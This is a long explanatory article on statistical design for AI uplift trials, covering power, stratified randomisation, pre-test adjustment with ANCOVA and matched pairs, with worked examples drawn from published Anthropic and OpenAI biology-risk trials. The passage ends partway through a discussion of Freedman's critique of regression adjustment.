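# Stratification, pre-test adjustment and within-participant designs in AI uplift trials

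## Why do small uplift trials miss real effects?

An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without access to an AI system. Researchers usually recruit volunteers and randomly assign them to two groups, called arms. One arm uses an AI system and the internet, the other uses only the internet, and the difference between their average scores is the estimate of uplift. Most trials test large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some measure a benefit, such as whether programmers write code faster. Others test whether a model would help someone cause harm, using a safe task in biology or cybersecurity as a stand-in, and AI developers cite the results when judging how risky a new model is.

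Random assignment would make the two arms equally able on average over many repetitions of a trial. In a single small trial, though, chance can easily put several of the ablest people in the same arm, and the estimate then combines the effect of the AI with that difference in ability. Recruiting more participants would tend to reduce the difference. Where they are too hard to find, researchers can try to learn more from each one by randomising separately within levels of expertise, adjusting for a test that participants take beforehand, or having each person work both with and without AI.

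### Why participants are scarce

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has the best description of who takes part in uplift trials. It draws on interviews in the summer of 2025 with 16 practitioners about 16 studies, 15 of them randomised controlled trials (RCTs) with at least two arms. Samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. The studies covered software, medicine and other fields as well as biology. Only seven looked at misuse, and several misuse trials with public details had far fewer than 110 participants.

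Uplift trials are small partly because each participant's work can take a long time. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run planning trials in which each participant worked for up to two days, and laboratory work can take longer. Participants with the right skills are also hard to recruit. One practitioner who wanted to study AI in legal work settled for law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Recruitment is even harder for misuse trials, because researchers can't recruit actual attackers and have to choose proxies.

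Security restrictions further limit who can take part. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for how developers report tests of dangerous capabilities, that some organisations use their own employees or only people with a security clearance. Each new model also needs a new trial with new people, whereas a developer can rerun a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for the model itself).

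### Where the spread in scores comes from

Suppose a trial scores each participant's work from 0 to 10. The scores will differ even within one arm, and the usual measure of how much they differ is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation, or SD. As a first approximation the variance splits into three parts:

variance of scores = differences between people + differences between tasks + noise

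Differences between people are stable ones, such as training, general ability, motivation and how well someone searches the web. They can be very large in a trial that mixes complete beginners with biology graduates. Differences between tasks matter when participants don't all do the same thing, because a high score may just mean an easy task. Noise is everything else, such as a bad night's sleep, a lucky guess, a generous grader, or a task that happens to suit one person.

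Separating the noise in each person's results from the differences between people shows how much a longer session can help. If each person does four tasks instead of one, the noise variance in that person's average falls to a quarter. The differences between people stay as large as before, since a strong participant is strong on all four tasks. Past some point, more hours per person add almost nothing, and researchers have to address the variation between people instead.

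AI access can also add variation. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but much more for the same person after six months of practice. Such differences in experience spread out the scores, especially in the AI arm.

### From spread to a missed effect

The average of *n* independent scores has a variance of SD²/*n*. The estimate of uplift is one average minus another, and the variances of two independent averages add up, which gives 2 × SD²/*n* when both arms have *n* people. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a trial's estimate and the value it would average over many repetitions:

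standard error = SD × √(2/*n*)

A conventional two-sided test at the 5% level counts a result as significant when the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a trial to pass that bar 80% of the time, the true effect has to sit another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a normal curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The sum is 2.80. So the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the trial would find with 80% power, is

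minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × standard error

Take a trial with 50 participants, 25 in each arm, and an SD of 2 points on the 10-point score. The standard error is 2 × √(2/25) = 0.57 points, and the minimum detectable effect is 1.58 points. (The 2.80 comes from the normal curve. The exact calculation for a sample this small gives about 1.62.)

Now suppose that the AI really does add one point, half a standard deviation, which many people would call a substantial improvement. The trial would reach significance only about 42% of the time. Otherwise, the researchers would report no significant difference, and a hurried reader would find that reassuring. Because an estimate has to exceed about 1.1 points to be significant, every significant result from this trial would overstate the true effect of one point.

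Small trials lose more power when participants break the rules. If one in five people in the internet-only arm used a chatbot at home and got the full benefit, a true effect of 1.58 points would be measured as 1.27 on average, and power would drop from 80% to about 61%. Paskov and colleagues record a practitioner's worry about this problem, with a comparison to drug trials, where the control group usually can't get the drug.

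The minimum detectable effect shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it, from 1.58 points to 0.79, takes four times as many people, or 100 in each arm instead of 25. Large trials can also lack power when success is rare. The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) was planned around 75 people per arm, and its researchers later estimated that it had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

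The formula also includes the SD, which the three techniques reduce. Stratified randomisation sorts people into levels of expertise and randomises within each level, which removes the differences between levels. Covariate adjustment removes the part of each person's result that was predicted by a pre-test, an unaided test of relevant knowledge or skill taken before randomisation. A crossover design has each person work in both conditions and compares people with themselves, which removes all stable differences between people, including those nobody thought to measure.

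Stratification, pre-test adjustment and within-participant designs do not eliminate noise. Researchers need to handle differences between tasks separately. They can give both arms the same tasks in the same proportions. In a crossover, they have to rotate tasks between conditions, because a person can't sensibly do the same task twice.

### What developers have published

AI developers report tests of this kind in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, but they report few of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), an indicator in the non-profit's comparison of AI companies, lists one trial from Anthropic and none from six other developers.

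That trial, for the model Claude Opus 4, is the closest to a novice trial among them. Each group had 8 to 10 people, contracted by Anthropic through two outside firms, who had up to two days for a written planning task. The institute's summary covers the arms, recruitment and grading, but mentions no stratification or adjustment.

The trials in later cards switched to specialists. Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a trial in which people with PhD-level training wrote a detailed laboratory protocol. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview gives that trial's group sizes, 10 with the model and 11 without. It also describes another such trial, which compared 12 people using the new model with 6 who had only the internet and 10 who used an earlier model. Each participant had 16 hours. The running text of both cards gives averages without intervals and doesn't mention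 stratification or adjustment for prior skill.

Group sizes alone are enough to estimate roughly how small an effect, in SDs, these trials could detect. When the arms differ in size, √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) replaces √(2/*n*).

| Trial | People per arm | Minimum detectable effect, in SDs |
|---|---|---|
| Median study in Paskov and colleagues, if split evenly | 55 and 55 | 0.53 |
| Worked example | 25 and 25 | 0.79 |
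| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 with AI, 11 without | 1.22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 in each | 1.25 to 1.40 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 with AI, 6 without | 1.40 |

For the three smallest trials these figures are 5 to 8% too optimistic, again because of the normal curve. An effect of 1.22 SDs is huge, because it means the average person with AI does better than almost nine in ten of the people without it. Effects that large do occur, and Anthropic reported significantly better protocols from the Mythos Preview group than from the six controls. So trials this small can confirm a very big effect, but they are poor at ruling out a moderate one, and missing a real effect is the mistake to worry about in a safety test.

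Trial conditions have changed too much for researchers to pool control groups from several trials into a larger one. Participants had two days in the Opus 4 version of the protocol trial and four in the Opus 4.5 version. Anthropic found that the later control group scored higher, so it compared each model only with its own controls.

McCaslin and colleagues briefly recommend that developers state what an uplift experiment has enough statistical power to show and what it doesn't, especially when limited resources keep the sample small. They accept that small studies can be informative but warn against overstating the conclusions. This advice is in an appendix of preliminary guidance, however. The 28 criteria on which their standard scores a report concern benchmarks, and one of them requires a measure of uncertainty for the model's scores. A developer could therefore meet all 28 and still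 publish an uplift trial on a dozen people without an uncertainty interval.

### Is power the wrong aim?

After running a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) came to think that this way of judging uplift studies is a mistake. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, they describe asking ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure, five with ChatGPT and the internet and five with the internet only.

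Three of the five participants with ChatGPT finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with ChatGPT and three without it had finished. Staff helped people who got stuck, which makes the results harder to interpret. Even without that help, a trial with five people per arm could detect only a very large effect. Since one control participant succeeded on the first attempt, all five people with ChatGPT would have had to succeed for a standard exact test to reach significance.

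Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense" for uplift studies. They argue that participants vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that the outcomes are too hard to measure. Regulators and designers don't currently face a go/no-go decision that needs one unambiguous answer. They would benefit from a detailed record of how AI changes people's behaviour, with several intermediate measures of success and notes from observers.

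The pilot had a problem that such notes can catch and a comparison of averages would miss. An early version of the setup used a ChatGPT model that took video and voice, and it repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

The pilot paper also gives a rule of thumb for sample size that doesn't use a power calculation. The AI arm should have about as many people as one divided by the chance that a determined attacker would give up after a failed attempt. If that chance is 1%, 100 people is a reasonable start, so as to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. But with 100 people and a 1% success rate, the chance of seeing even one success is 63%, and raising it to 95% takes about 300 people. That chance is a form of power, so power still matters when choosing the sample size. The paper acknowledges that a larger study is better, other things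 being equal, and that measuring the size of the uplift would take more participants.

The stronger reply concerns how developers use the results. Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic set two thresholds, either of which would count as an important signal of rising capability: an average score more than double the control group's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors per protocol. The trial found a score ratio of 1.97 and an average of 5.8 critical errors. Anthropic called the thresholds highly conservative and did not treat them as a go/no-go rule, which gives some support to the Los Alamos view. Still, it judged an effect size against a threshold, and the score ratio was just below that threshold.

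With 10 people in one arm and 11 in the other, the trial is too small to distinguish a ratio of 1.97 from a ratio of 2. If, for illustration, scores in both groups had an SD of 0.15 on the trial's scale from 0 to 1, the 95% interval around the ratio would run from roughly 1.5 to 2.6. The data would then be consistent with an effect well below the threshold of 2 or well above it.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) did publish an interval for its trial, which tested novices on sets of biology questions. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with the internet only, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is wide, but all of it lies above 2, so a reader whose threshold is a doubling can tell that the result exceeds it. The tasks were very different from writing a protocol, and the two ratios aren't comparable,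 but a protocol-writing trial could report its interval in the same way.

So the objection is much stronger against reporting only "significant" or "not significant" than against estimating an effect with its uncertainty. One practitioner in Paskov and colleagues similarly asked for explicit estimates of the effect instead of tests that only establish its direction. Both approaches need the standard error, which also sets the width of the interval, about 1.1 points on each side of the estimate in the 50-person example. A team can publish that interval and also keep careful notes on details such as the imaginary red buttons.

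Before a trial starts, researchers can partly measure the variation between people that the Los Alamos team gives as a reason to abandon statistical power. Expertise is the easiest part to measure, since a short questionnaire about training and experience will separate most beginners from most specialists.

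## What does randomising within levels of expertise achieve?

Stratified randomisation uses the answers to such a questionnaire to group participants by expertise, into strata, before assigning anyone to an arm. *Adjusting Treatment Effect Estimates by Post-Stratification in Randomized Experiments* (Miratrix, Sekhon and Yu, 2012) describes the strata as mini-experiments. Each one compares experts with experts or students with students, and the trial's result is an average over them.

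### From questionnaire to estimate

Suppose that 25 participants in the 50-person trial from the last section are experts and 25 are students. The researchers define what counts as an expert and classify everyone before assigning anyone to a trial group. Otherwise, access to the AI could affect how people rate their own skill, or a researcher could reclassify someone after seeing their score.

They then assign people in small blocks. In a block of four, a computer puts two AI places and two internet-only places in a random order, and the next four experts to enrol take them in turn. The students have their own sequence of blocks. After six full blocks, 12 experts are in each arm, and the 25th goes to one arm or the other at random. Blocks keep the split nearly equal even if recruitment stops early. Staff who enrol people shouldn't see the sequence, because anyone who knows the block size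 can work out the last place in a block from the first three.

When the scores are in, the analyst calculates the uplift in each stratum and averages the results:

estimate = experts' share × experts' uplift + students' share × students' uplift

Each stratum is usually weighted by its share of the participants, so here both weights are one half. Suppose experts average 7 points with AI and 6 without, and students average 5 with AI and 4 without. Uplift is then one point in each stratum and one point overall.

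### How much precision it buys

Stratification removes the 2-point gap between experts and students from the noise, because it compares participants only with others in the same stratum. Each group's average is 1 point from the overall average, so the variance between strata is 1² = 1, which is 25% of the example's total variance of 2² = 4. The remaining variance of 3 gives an SD of 1.73 within each stratum.

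The standard error shrinks by a factor of √(1 − 0.25), from 0.57 points to 0.49, and the minimum detectable effect falls from 1.58 points to 1.37. An unstratified trial would need about 67 people to do as well. Other gaps give very different results, if the total SD stays at 2 points:

| Gap between experts and students | Share of variance between strata | Minimum detectable effect | Unstratified trial of equal precision |
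|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | 1.58 | 50 people |
| 1 point | 6% | 1.53 | 53 people |
| 2 points | 25% | 1.37 | 67 people |
| 3 points | 56% | 1.05 | 114 people |

The gain in precision from stratifying by expertise grows with the square of the difference in average outcomes between the strata. Using two strata can therefore help a lot in a trial that mixes beginners with biology graduates, but splitting specialists with similar training by job title adds almost nothing.

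Stratifying on a variable that doesn't predict the outcome does very little harm if every stratum sends the same share of people to the AI arm. *Block what you can, except when you shouldn't* (2020) shows how unequal shares can do harm. Suppose 20 of the 25 experts got AI but only 5 of the 25 students did. The stratified standard error would be 0.61, larger than with no strata, because each stratum would have an arm of only five people. The raw difference between the arms would also be wrong, at 2.2 points instead of 1. In the paper's simulations, even slightly unequal shares reduced the benefit of stratifying when the stratifying variable predicted the outcome weakly.

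### Balance by design or correction afterwards?

Suppose instead that the researchers ignore expertise and randomly assign 25 of the 50 people to each arm. About 9% of the time, one arm will get at least 16 of the 25 experts. If the AI arm gets 16 experts, its average is 6.28 points and the internet-only average is 4.72. The raw difference is 1.56 points, although AI adds exactly one point to everyone's score.

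An analyst who knows who the experts are can correct for this after the trial by computing the uplift within each group and averaging as before. Miratrix and colleagues found that this method, called post-stratification, is nearly as precise as randomising within strata. The difference in variance shrinks with the square of the sample size. In the 50-person example, the variance is about 2% higher with post-stratification than with the stratified design, because an uneven split leaves some within-group averages based on fewer people. This raises the minimum detectable effect from 1.37 to 1.39 points.

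A team that didn't stratify can still get most of the average gain in precision by adjusting for expertise in the analysis. Stratifying matters more when a stratum is tiny. In a trial of 20 people with 4 experts, simple randomisation into equal arms puts all four experts in the same arm about 9% of the time, which makes it impossible to compare experts across arms. Stratified assignment prevents this. It also commits the researchers to their groups in advance, so readers have less reason to suspect them of trying several groupings and keeping the one with the best result.

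Li (2025), in *Bridging Stratification and Regression Adjustment*, makes a similar argument for stratifying even when researchers plan to adjust with a regression (covered in the next section). Balance at the start gives some protection if the adjustment goes wrong.

### The mistake of stratifying and not adjusting

Researchers can stratify the assignment perfectly and still lose the benefit by running an ordinary comparison of the two arms' averages. The estimate is fine because the arms are balanced, but the standard error is wrong. *Handling misclassified stratification variables in the analysis of randomised trials* credits Kahan and Morris with the intuitive explanation that stratification makes the two averages correlated.

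The usual standard error formula adds the variances of the two arms' averages, treating them as independent. Without strata, one arm can get more experts by chance, which raises its average and lowers the other's, and the formula accounts for this. Stratifying prevents this imbalance, but the formula still uses the full SD of 2 in each arm, which includes the spread between experts and students. It therefore gives a standard error of 0.57 when the real one is 0.49, making the interval about 15% too wide.

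In the example, the test would give a false positive only 2.4% of the time instead of 5%. Statisticians call such a test conservative, and it has less power. With a true uplift of one point, the correct analysis reaches significance about 53% of the time, while the analysis that ignores the strata does so 41% of the time, no better than the 42% for a trial that never stratified.

Sullivan, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Categorisation of continuous covariates for stratified randomisation*, found the same pattern in simulated trials of 200 people with a true effect of zero. In the most extreme case, where the two strata differed sharply, the unadjusted analysis had a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Adjusting for the strata restored it to about 5%.

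Medical researchers often make the mistake of not adjusting for the factors they stratified on. Kahan and Morris (2012), in *Reporting and analysis of trials using stratified randomisation in leading medical journals*, reported that only 26% of studies adjusted for the balancing factors in their main analysis. Sullivan and colleagues looked at trials published in the same four journals in 2022. Of the 32 that had stratified on a continuous variable such as age, 10 made no adjustment in the overall comparison.

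### How many strata?

Using more than two strata can improve precision, but using too many can reduce it. Miratrix and colleagues simulated a 200-person experiment, dividing people into between 1 and 20 groups by a continuous score that predicted the outcome and post-stratifying on those groups. The variance fell sharply at first, levelled off and then rose, and five groups worked best. They also divided samples of various sizes into groups of about ten people using a score unrelated to the outcome, and post-stratification was then about 15% worse than no adjustment.

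The number of strata also grows quickly when researchers stratify on several characteristics. Three levels of expertise, two levels of experience with AI and two study sites make 12 strata, or about four people per stratum in a 50-person trial. Many blocks would never fill, and the resulting imbalances could add up across the trial. In *Treatment allocation by minimisation*, Altman and Bland (2005) say that stratifying on several variables is not effective in small trials. They recommend minimisation, which assigns each new participant so that the arms, including everyone already enrolled, stay as similar as possible on all the chosen characteristics.

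Using too few strata loses information when the underlying measure is continuous, such as a pre-test score. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and researchers split them at the median. The mean of each half is then 0.80 SDs from the overall mean, so the variance between the halves is 0.80², or 64% of the total. The other 36% remains within the halves, where somebody just above the median counts the same as the best scorer.

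If the score is linearly related to the outcome, the median split loses the same 36% of the variance the score could have explained. A pre-test that explains 25% of the variance would explain only 16% after the split, raising the minimum detectable effect from 1.37 to 1.45 points. Three equal groups lose about 21% and five lose about 10%, which helps explain why adding more strata soon brings little further benefit.

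Researchers can reduce this loss by stratifying on the two halves and then adjusting for the original scores in the analysis. Sullivan and colleagues recommend this, and in one of their simulations it reduced the standard error from 0.154 to 0.138. None of the 32 trials in their review had done it.

### Matched pairs

Strata can be as small as two people, one with AI and one without. *On the Efficiency of Highly Stratified Experiments* (2023) gives a simple way to form these pairs, by ranking participants on a single score and pairing neighbours. Partners then have nearly the same score, so pairing captures almost all the variation in outcomes that the score can explain, whereas splitting participants at the median loses some of it.

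Researchers disagree about whether strata should be as small as pairs, and much of the disagreement is about how to estimate uncertainty. With only one person per arm, the analyst can't measure the noise within a pair and has to estimate it from how much the 25 pair differences vary. Those differences vary partly because of noise and partly because the AI helps some pairs more than others. The standard calculation can't separate these causes, so the interval is too wide when uplift varies a lot. Miratrix and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to compare each pair with another pair that has similar characteristics. Strata of four, with two people in each arm, also solve the problem, and their members are only slightly less closely matched.

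With 25 differences instead of 50 separate scores, the test also has less information about the noise, so the cut-off for significance rises from 2.01 to 2.06 standard errors. Pairing on a score that explains more than about 5% of the variance roughly offsets this small loss. Cytrynbaum is more favourable to pairs, finding that a regression with treatment, covariates and a separate term for each pair is the most precise choice in large samples. That result is a weaker argument for pairing in small uplift trials.

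Practical problems seem more serious to me than the statistical ones in trials of this kind.

If one member of a matched pair drops out of a trial that lasts several days, the other no longer has a match. Ranking everyone also requires all the scores before the first assignment, but participants often arrive in batches. Li shows that researchers can ease this second problem by rematching people across batches.

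### OpenAI's 2024 biology trial

The best-known uplift trial stratified by expertise is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomised each cohort separately, so that 25 experts and 25 students could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the trial's design is still instructive.

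Everyone answered the same five written research tasks in random order, in a session of up to five hours. Graders who didn't know whether a participant had used the model scored each answer from 1 to 10. These were the average gains from GPT-4:

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness | +0.82 | +0.41 |

OpenAI called the uplift mild and not large enough to be conclusive. In the text, it reported these averages without confidence intervals or an estimate that combines the cohorts. It compared the arms separately for each outcome, task and cohort, and found no significant differences after a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for each test stricter as the number of tests grows. According to a footnote, the accuracy difference would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, with no correction.

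That footnote matters because the trial's analysis lost much of the available statistical power. With 25 people per arm, a single uncorrected two-sided test within a cohort can detect an effect of about 0.79 SDs. Five outcomes, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 tests. If the correction covered all 50, each one-sided test could detect an effect of about 1.11 SDs. A single stratified test of total accuracy across both cohorts could have detected about 0.56 SDs.

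Weighting the cohorts equally gives an average accuracy gain of 0.57 points, but this average mixes two treatments because the experts and the students used different versions of GPT-4. The gap between the cohorts could therefore come from differences between the models as well as between the people. OpenAI also found that its students were more educated and experienced than expected, with a median age of 25, and declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts.

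### Whose uplift is it?

The 0.57 figure is the uplift for a sample that was half experts and half students, because OpenAI recruited 50 of each. Even if both groups had used the same model, it would not describe either one. A policymaker concerned about beginners needs the uplift for beginners alone.

Recruiting experts does not make the estimate of uplift for students more precise. In the 50-person example, the stratified trial can detect an average uplift of 1.37 points, but its 25 students alone can detect only an uplift of 1.94 points or more. A trial of 50 students could detect an uplift of 1.37 points for students without stratification, because the extra variance came from including experts.

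Researchers could instead keep the mixed sample and weight the results to match the population they care about. If 90% of that population are novices, they can give the students a weight of 0.9 and the experts 0.1. The estimate then reflects the right population, but it depends mostly on 25 people, and the minimum detectable effect rises to 1.76 points, which is worse than in the original trial with no strata. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers sometimes choose a more carefully selected sample to reduce variance, even though it is smaller or less representative. When the question is about novices, a sample limited to novices is also more relevant.

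Some researchers want a mixed sample so that they can test whether AI helps novices more than experts. With two equal strata, detecting a difference between them as large as the average uplift takes four times as many people as detecting the average uplift itself. If the uplift within each stratum has a standard error of *s*, the average of the two uplifts has a standard error of *s*/√2, while the difference between them has a standard error of *s* × √2. That is twice as large, and halving a standard error takes four times as many people.

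The 50-person trial could detect a difference between experts' and students' uplift only if it were at least 2.74 points. Detecting a difference of 1.37 points would take 200 people, four times as many. Many trials would need an even larger increase, because a difference between groups is often smaller than the average effect. If it is half as large, the trial needs 16 times as many people as it would to detect the average effect.

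### Current advice

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Gipiškis et al., 2026) gives the most detailed recommendations. Under Guideline 12 of 33, researchers should measure both AI literacy, meaning skill at using AI tools, and expertise in the subject before randomising. In trials with fewer than 500 participants, they should randomise in blocks within strata. They should also record the software and random seed, who assigned participants and how the assignment was concealed, and then report how well the arms balanced.

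Stratification is sensible, but Gipiškis and colleagues overstate its benefits when they say it enables adequately powered subgroup analyses. It ensures that both arms contain people from each subgroup, but it doesn't add participants. According to their guideline 9, testing an interaction (a difference in effect between groups) takes about four times the sample needed to test a main effect.

Guideline 9 is also hard for small trials to follow. It recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 SDs with a significance threshold of 0.005 or stricter, which takes roughly 330 to 590 people at 80% power without stratification. In the 50-person example, the stricter threshold would raise the stratified trial's minimum detectable effect from 1.37 points to 1.79, more than cancelling the gain from stratifying. That threshold is meant to keep false positives from setting precedents in a young field.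 OpenAI argued the opposite for risk evaluations, where missing a real effect may do much more harm than a false alarm, and its argument is stronger for a misuse trial. Gipiškis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the framework improves research.

Practitioners already follow parts of guideline 12. Those interviewed by Paskov and colleagues reported stratifying on prior experience with AI, screening recruits for it, giving everyone introductory training and controlling for skill in the analysis. Researchers may also choose strata for logistical reasons, as in the mid-2025 laboratory trial with novices.

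Measuring both AI literacy and subject expertise is easier than stratifying on both. Around half of the students in OpenAI's trial used language models every day, but very few of the experts did, so stratifying on both characteristics would have left hardly anyone in the stratum of expert daily users. In a trial of that size, researchers could stratify on subject expertise alone, record how much each person uses AI, and account for that use in the analysis.

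## How much does adjusting for a pre-test score save?

Stratifying by expertise treats everyone within a level as equal. A pre-test gives each person a score of their own, and covariate adjustment uses all of it. The standard method is analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), which despite its name is a regression. Vickers and Altman (2001), in *Analysing controlled trials with baseline and follow up measurements*, write it as one equation for everyone in the trial:

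outcome = constant + *a* × pre-test score + *b* × arm

Arm is 1 for people with AI and 0 for people with the internet only. The regression finds the constant, *a* and *b* that minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. On a graph of outcome against pre-test score, the fitted equation gives two parallel lines, one for each arm. Both lines have slope *a*, and the vertical gap between them, *b*, is the estimated uplift.

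Suppose that the 50 participants in the running example take a pre-test that, like the outcome, runs from 0 to 10 and has an SD of 2. By chance the AI arm averages 5.5 on it and the internet-only arm 5.0. After the trial the averages are 6.3 and 5.0, a raw difference of 1.3 points. If the slope is 0.6, people who start half a point ahead should finish 0.3 points ahead without any help from AI, so the adjusted uplift is 1.0. In general:

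adjusted uplift = difference in outcomes − *a* × difference in pre-test scores

A gap of half a point on the pre-test is less than one standard error, so gaps of that size are routine.

### Where the saving comes from

The adjusted uplift is a comparison between the arms of one new quantity, each person's outcome minus *a* times their pre-test score. The precision of the trial therefore depends on how much that quantity varies. When the pre-test and the outcome have the same SD and correlate at *r*, its variance is

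SD² × (1 + *a*² − 2*ar*) = SD² × [(1 − *r*²) + (*a* − *r*)²]

In the second form, the term (*a* − *r*)² can't be negative and is zero when *a* equals *r*. The best slope is therefore *r*, which is the slope the regression estimates. The variance is then 1 − *r*² times its unadjusted value. If the two tests use different scales, the best slope changes but the factor of 1 − *r*² does not. *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* has the same factor in its planning formula, where it multiplies the number of people needed in each arm.

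Adjusting for the pre-test score multiplies the standard error by √(1 − *r*²). At *r* = 0.6 this factor is 0.8, so the standard error in the example falls from 0.57 points to 0.45 and the minimum detectable effect from 1.58 points to 1.27.

| *r* | Variance left after adjusting | Minimum detectable effect | Unadjusted trial of equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.58 | 50 people |
| 0.3 | 91% | 1.51 | 55 people |
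| 0.5 | 75% | 1.37 | 67 people |
| 0.6 | 64% | 1.27 | 78 people |
| 0.7 | 51% | 1.13 | 98 people |

The saving depends on the square of *r*, so a weak pre-test helps much less than a strong one. Raising *r* from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the benefit from the equivalent of 5 extra participants to 48.

A team that has already stratified by expertise can't add this saving to the earlier one, because experts also tend to do better on the pre-test. In the example, expertise had a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, so it explained 25% of the variance. If the pre-test correlates at 0.6 with the outcome and at 0.5 with expertise, the two together explain about 41% of the variance, less than the 61% obtained by adding their separate shares. The minimum detectable effect is then 1.21 points, compared with 1.37 for strata alone and 1.27 for the pre-test alone.

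### Subtracting the pre-test instead

Many researchers simply subtract each person's pre-test score from their outcome and compare the average gains, or change scores. This is the same calculation with the slope *a* fixed at 1. It gives a variance factor of 2(1 − *r*), which is larger than ANCOVA's by (1 − *r*)².

| *r* | Variance after subtracting | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 140% | 1.87 |
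| 0.5 | 100% | 1.58 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 1.42 |
| 0.7 | 60% | 1.23 |

Below *r* = 0.5, subtracting the pre-test score is worse than ignoring it, because subtraction adds more variance from noise in the pre-test than it removes from differences in ability. In an example from Vickers and Altman with a correlation of 0.6, a trial needs 85 patients if researchers compare final scores, 68 if they compare change scores and 54 if they use ANCOVA.

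Subtracting pre-test scores also overcorrects for chance differences between the arms. In the example above, it removes the whole half-point gap and gives an uplift of 0.8, when the answer is 1.0. People with high pre-test scores have often been a little lucky, so on average their next score is closer to the mean, an effect called regression to the mean. Vickers and Altman show the problem in a trial of acupuncture for shoulder pain with 52 patients, where the treated group started with better scores by chance. The original analysis of change scores underestimated the benefit, which ANCOVA put at 12.7 points on a 100-point scale.

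The statistical literature almost unanimously favours ANCOVA. Frison (1994), in *Analysis of repeated measures in clinical trials using summary statistics*, derived the variances of the competing methods for trials that measure patients several times, and ANCOVA's was the lowest. The simulations in *Bias, precision and statistical power of analysis of covariance* led to the same recommendation, with a specific warning against change scores when the correlation between pre-test and post-test scores is small to moderate. According to *The Ancova model for comparing two groups*, ANCOVA and change scores generally test different hypotheses and can disagree about groups that differed from the start. Randomisation makes the arms equal on average at the start, so in a randomised trial both methods estimate the same uplift and the choice between them depends on precision.

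Vickers and Altman accept change scores as a reasonable alternative when *r* is above about 0.8, as it often is in stable conditions such as obesity. A short unaided knowledge test is unlikely to predict performance on a long written task that well. Change scores also make sense only if the pre-test and the outcome measure the same thing on the same scale, and many pre-tests don't meet that condition.

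### What adjustment costs a small trial

The factor 1 − *r*² assumes that the researchers know the best slope. In practice they estimate it from the same 20 or 50 people, and an error in the slope feeds into the uplift whenever the arms differ on the pre-test. Given the pre-test scores, the regression's variance is larger by this fraction:

(gap between arms)² ÷ (sum of squared deviations within arms), relative to 2/*n*

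If the scores are normally distributed, this extra term averages 1/(*N* − 4), where *N* is the number of people in the whole trial. Frison's thesis includes a table of the same penalty for particular pre-test gaps and notes that it doesn't depend on the correlation, so the penalty is as large for a useless covariate as for a good one.

With 50 people, estimating the pre-test slope adds about 2% to the variance of the estimated effect, which raises the minimum detectable effect at *r* = 0.6 from 1.27 to 1.28. With 20 people, it adds 6%. Adjustment improves precision when *r*² is greater than 1/(*N* − 3), so *r* must exceed 0.24 with 20 people and 0.15 with 50.

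The price rises quickly with more covariates. With *k* of them, the variance is multiplied by (*N* − 3)/(*N* − *k* − 3), and together they must explain more than *k*/(*N* − 3) of the variance in outcomes just to break even:

| Covariates | Needed with 20 people | Needed with 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 2% |
| 3 | 18% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 11% |
| 10 | 59% | 21% |

Each covariate also slightly raises the cut-off for significance, a smaller drawback that these figures leave out. If a 20-person trial adjusts for age, degree, years in the laboratory, hours of chatbot use and typing speed, and none of these predicts the outcome, the variance of the estimated effect goes up by 42%.

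An additional covariate helps only if it explains enough of the variance that the others leave unexplained. Suppose a 20-person trial already adjusts for a pre-test with *r* = 0.6. A second test improves precision only if it explains more than one-sixteenth of the remaining 64% of the variance, or 4% of the total. A second test of similar knowledge may not explain that much, and averaging the two tests into one score is often better than adjusting for each separately.

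One good pre-test is still worth having in very small trials. In Anthropic's protocol trial for Claude Opus 4.5, a pre-test with *r* = 0.6 would have lowered the minimum detectable effect from 1.22 SDs to about 1.0, even after allowing for the precision lost in estimating the adjustment. Adding roughly ten participants would have had the same effect.

### Freedman's objection

So far we have assumed that the regression equation is true, with parallel straight lines and the same uplift for everybody. David Freedman argued that a randomised trial gives no reason to believe this. His paper *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments* (2008) starts from a model that Jerzy Neyman proposed in 1923, in which each participant has a fixed score that they would get under each treatment. Researchers see only one of these scores, and only the assignment of treatments is random.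 The model does not require straight lines or equal effects.

Freedman showed that three things can then go wrong:

- The adjusted estimate can be biased, meaning that it is off target on average over all possible assignments, although the bias shrinks in proportion to the sample size.
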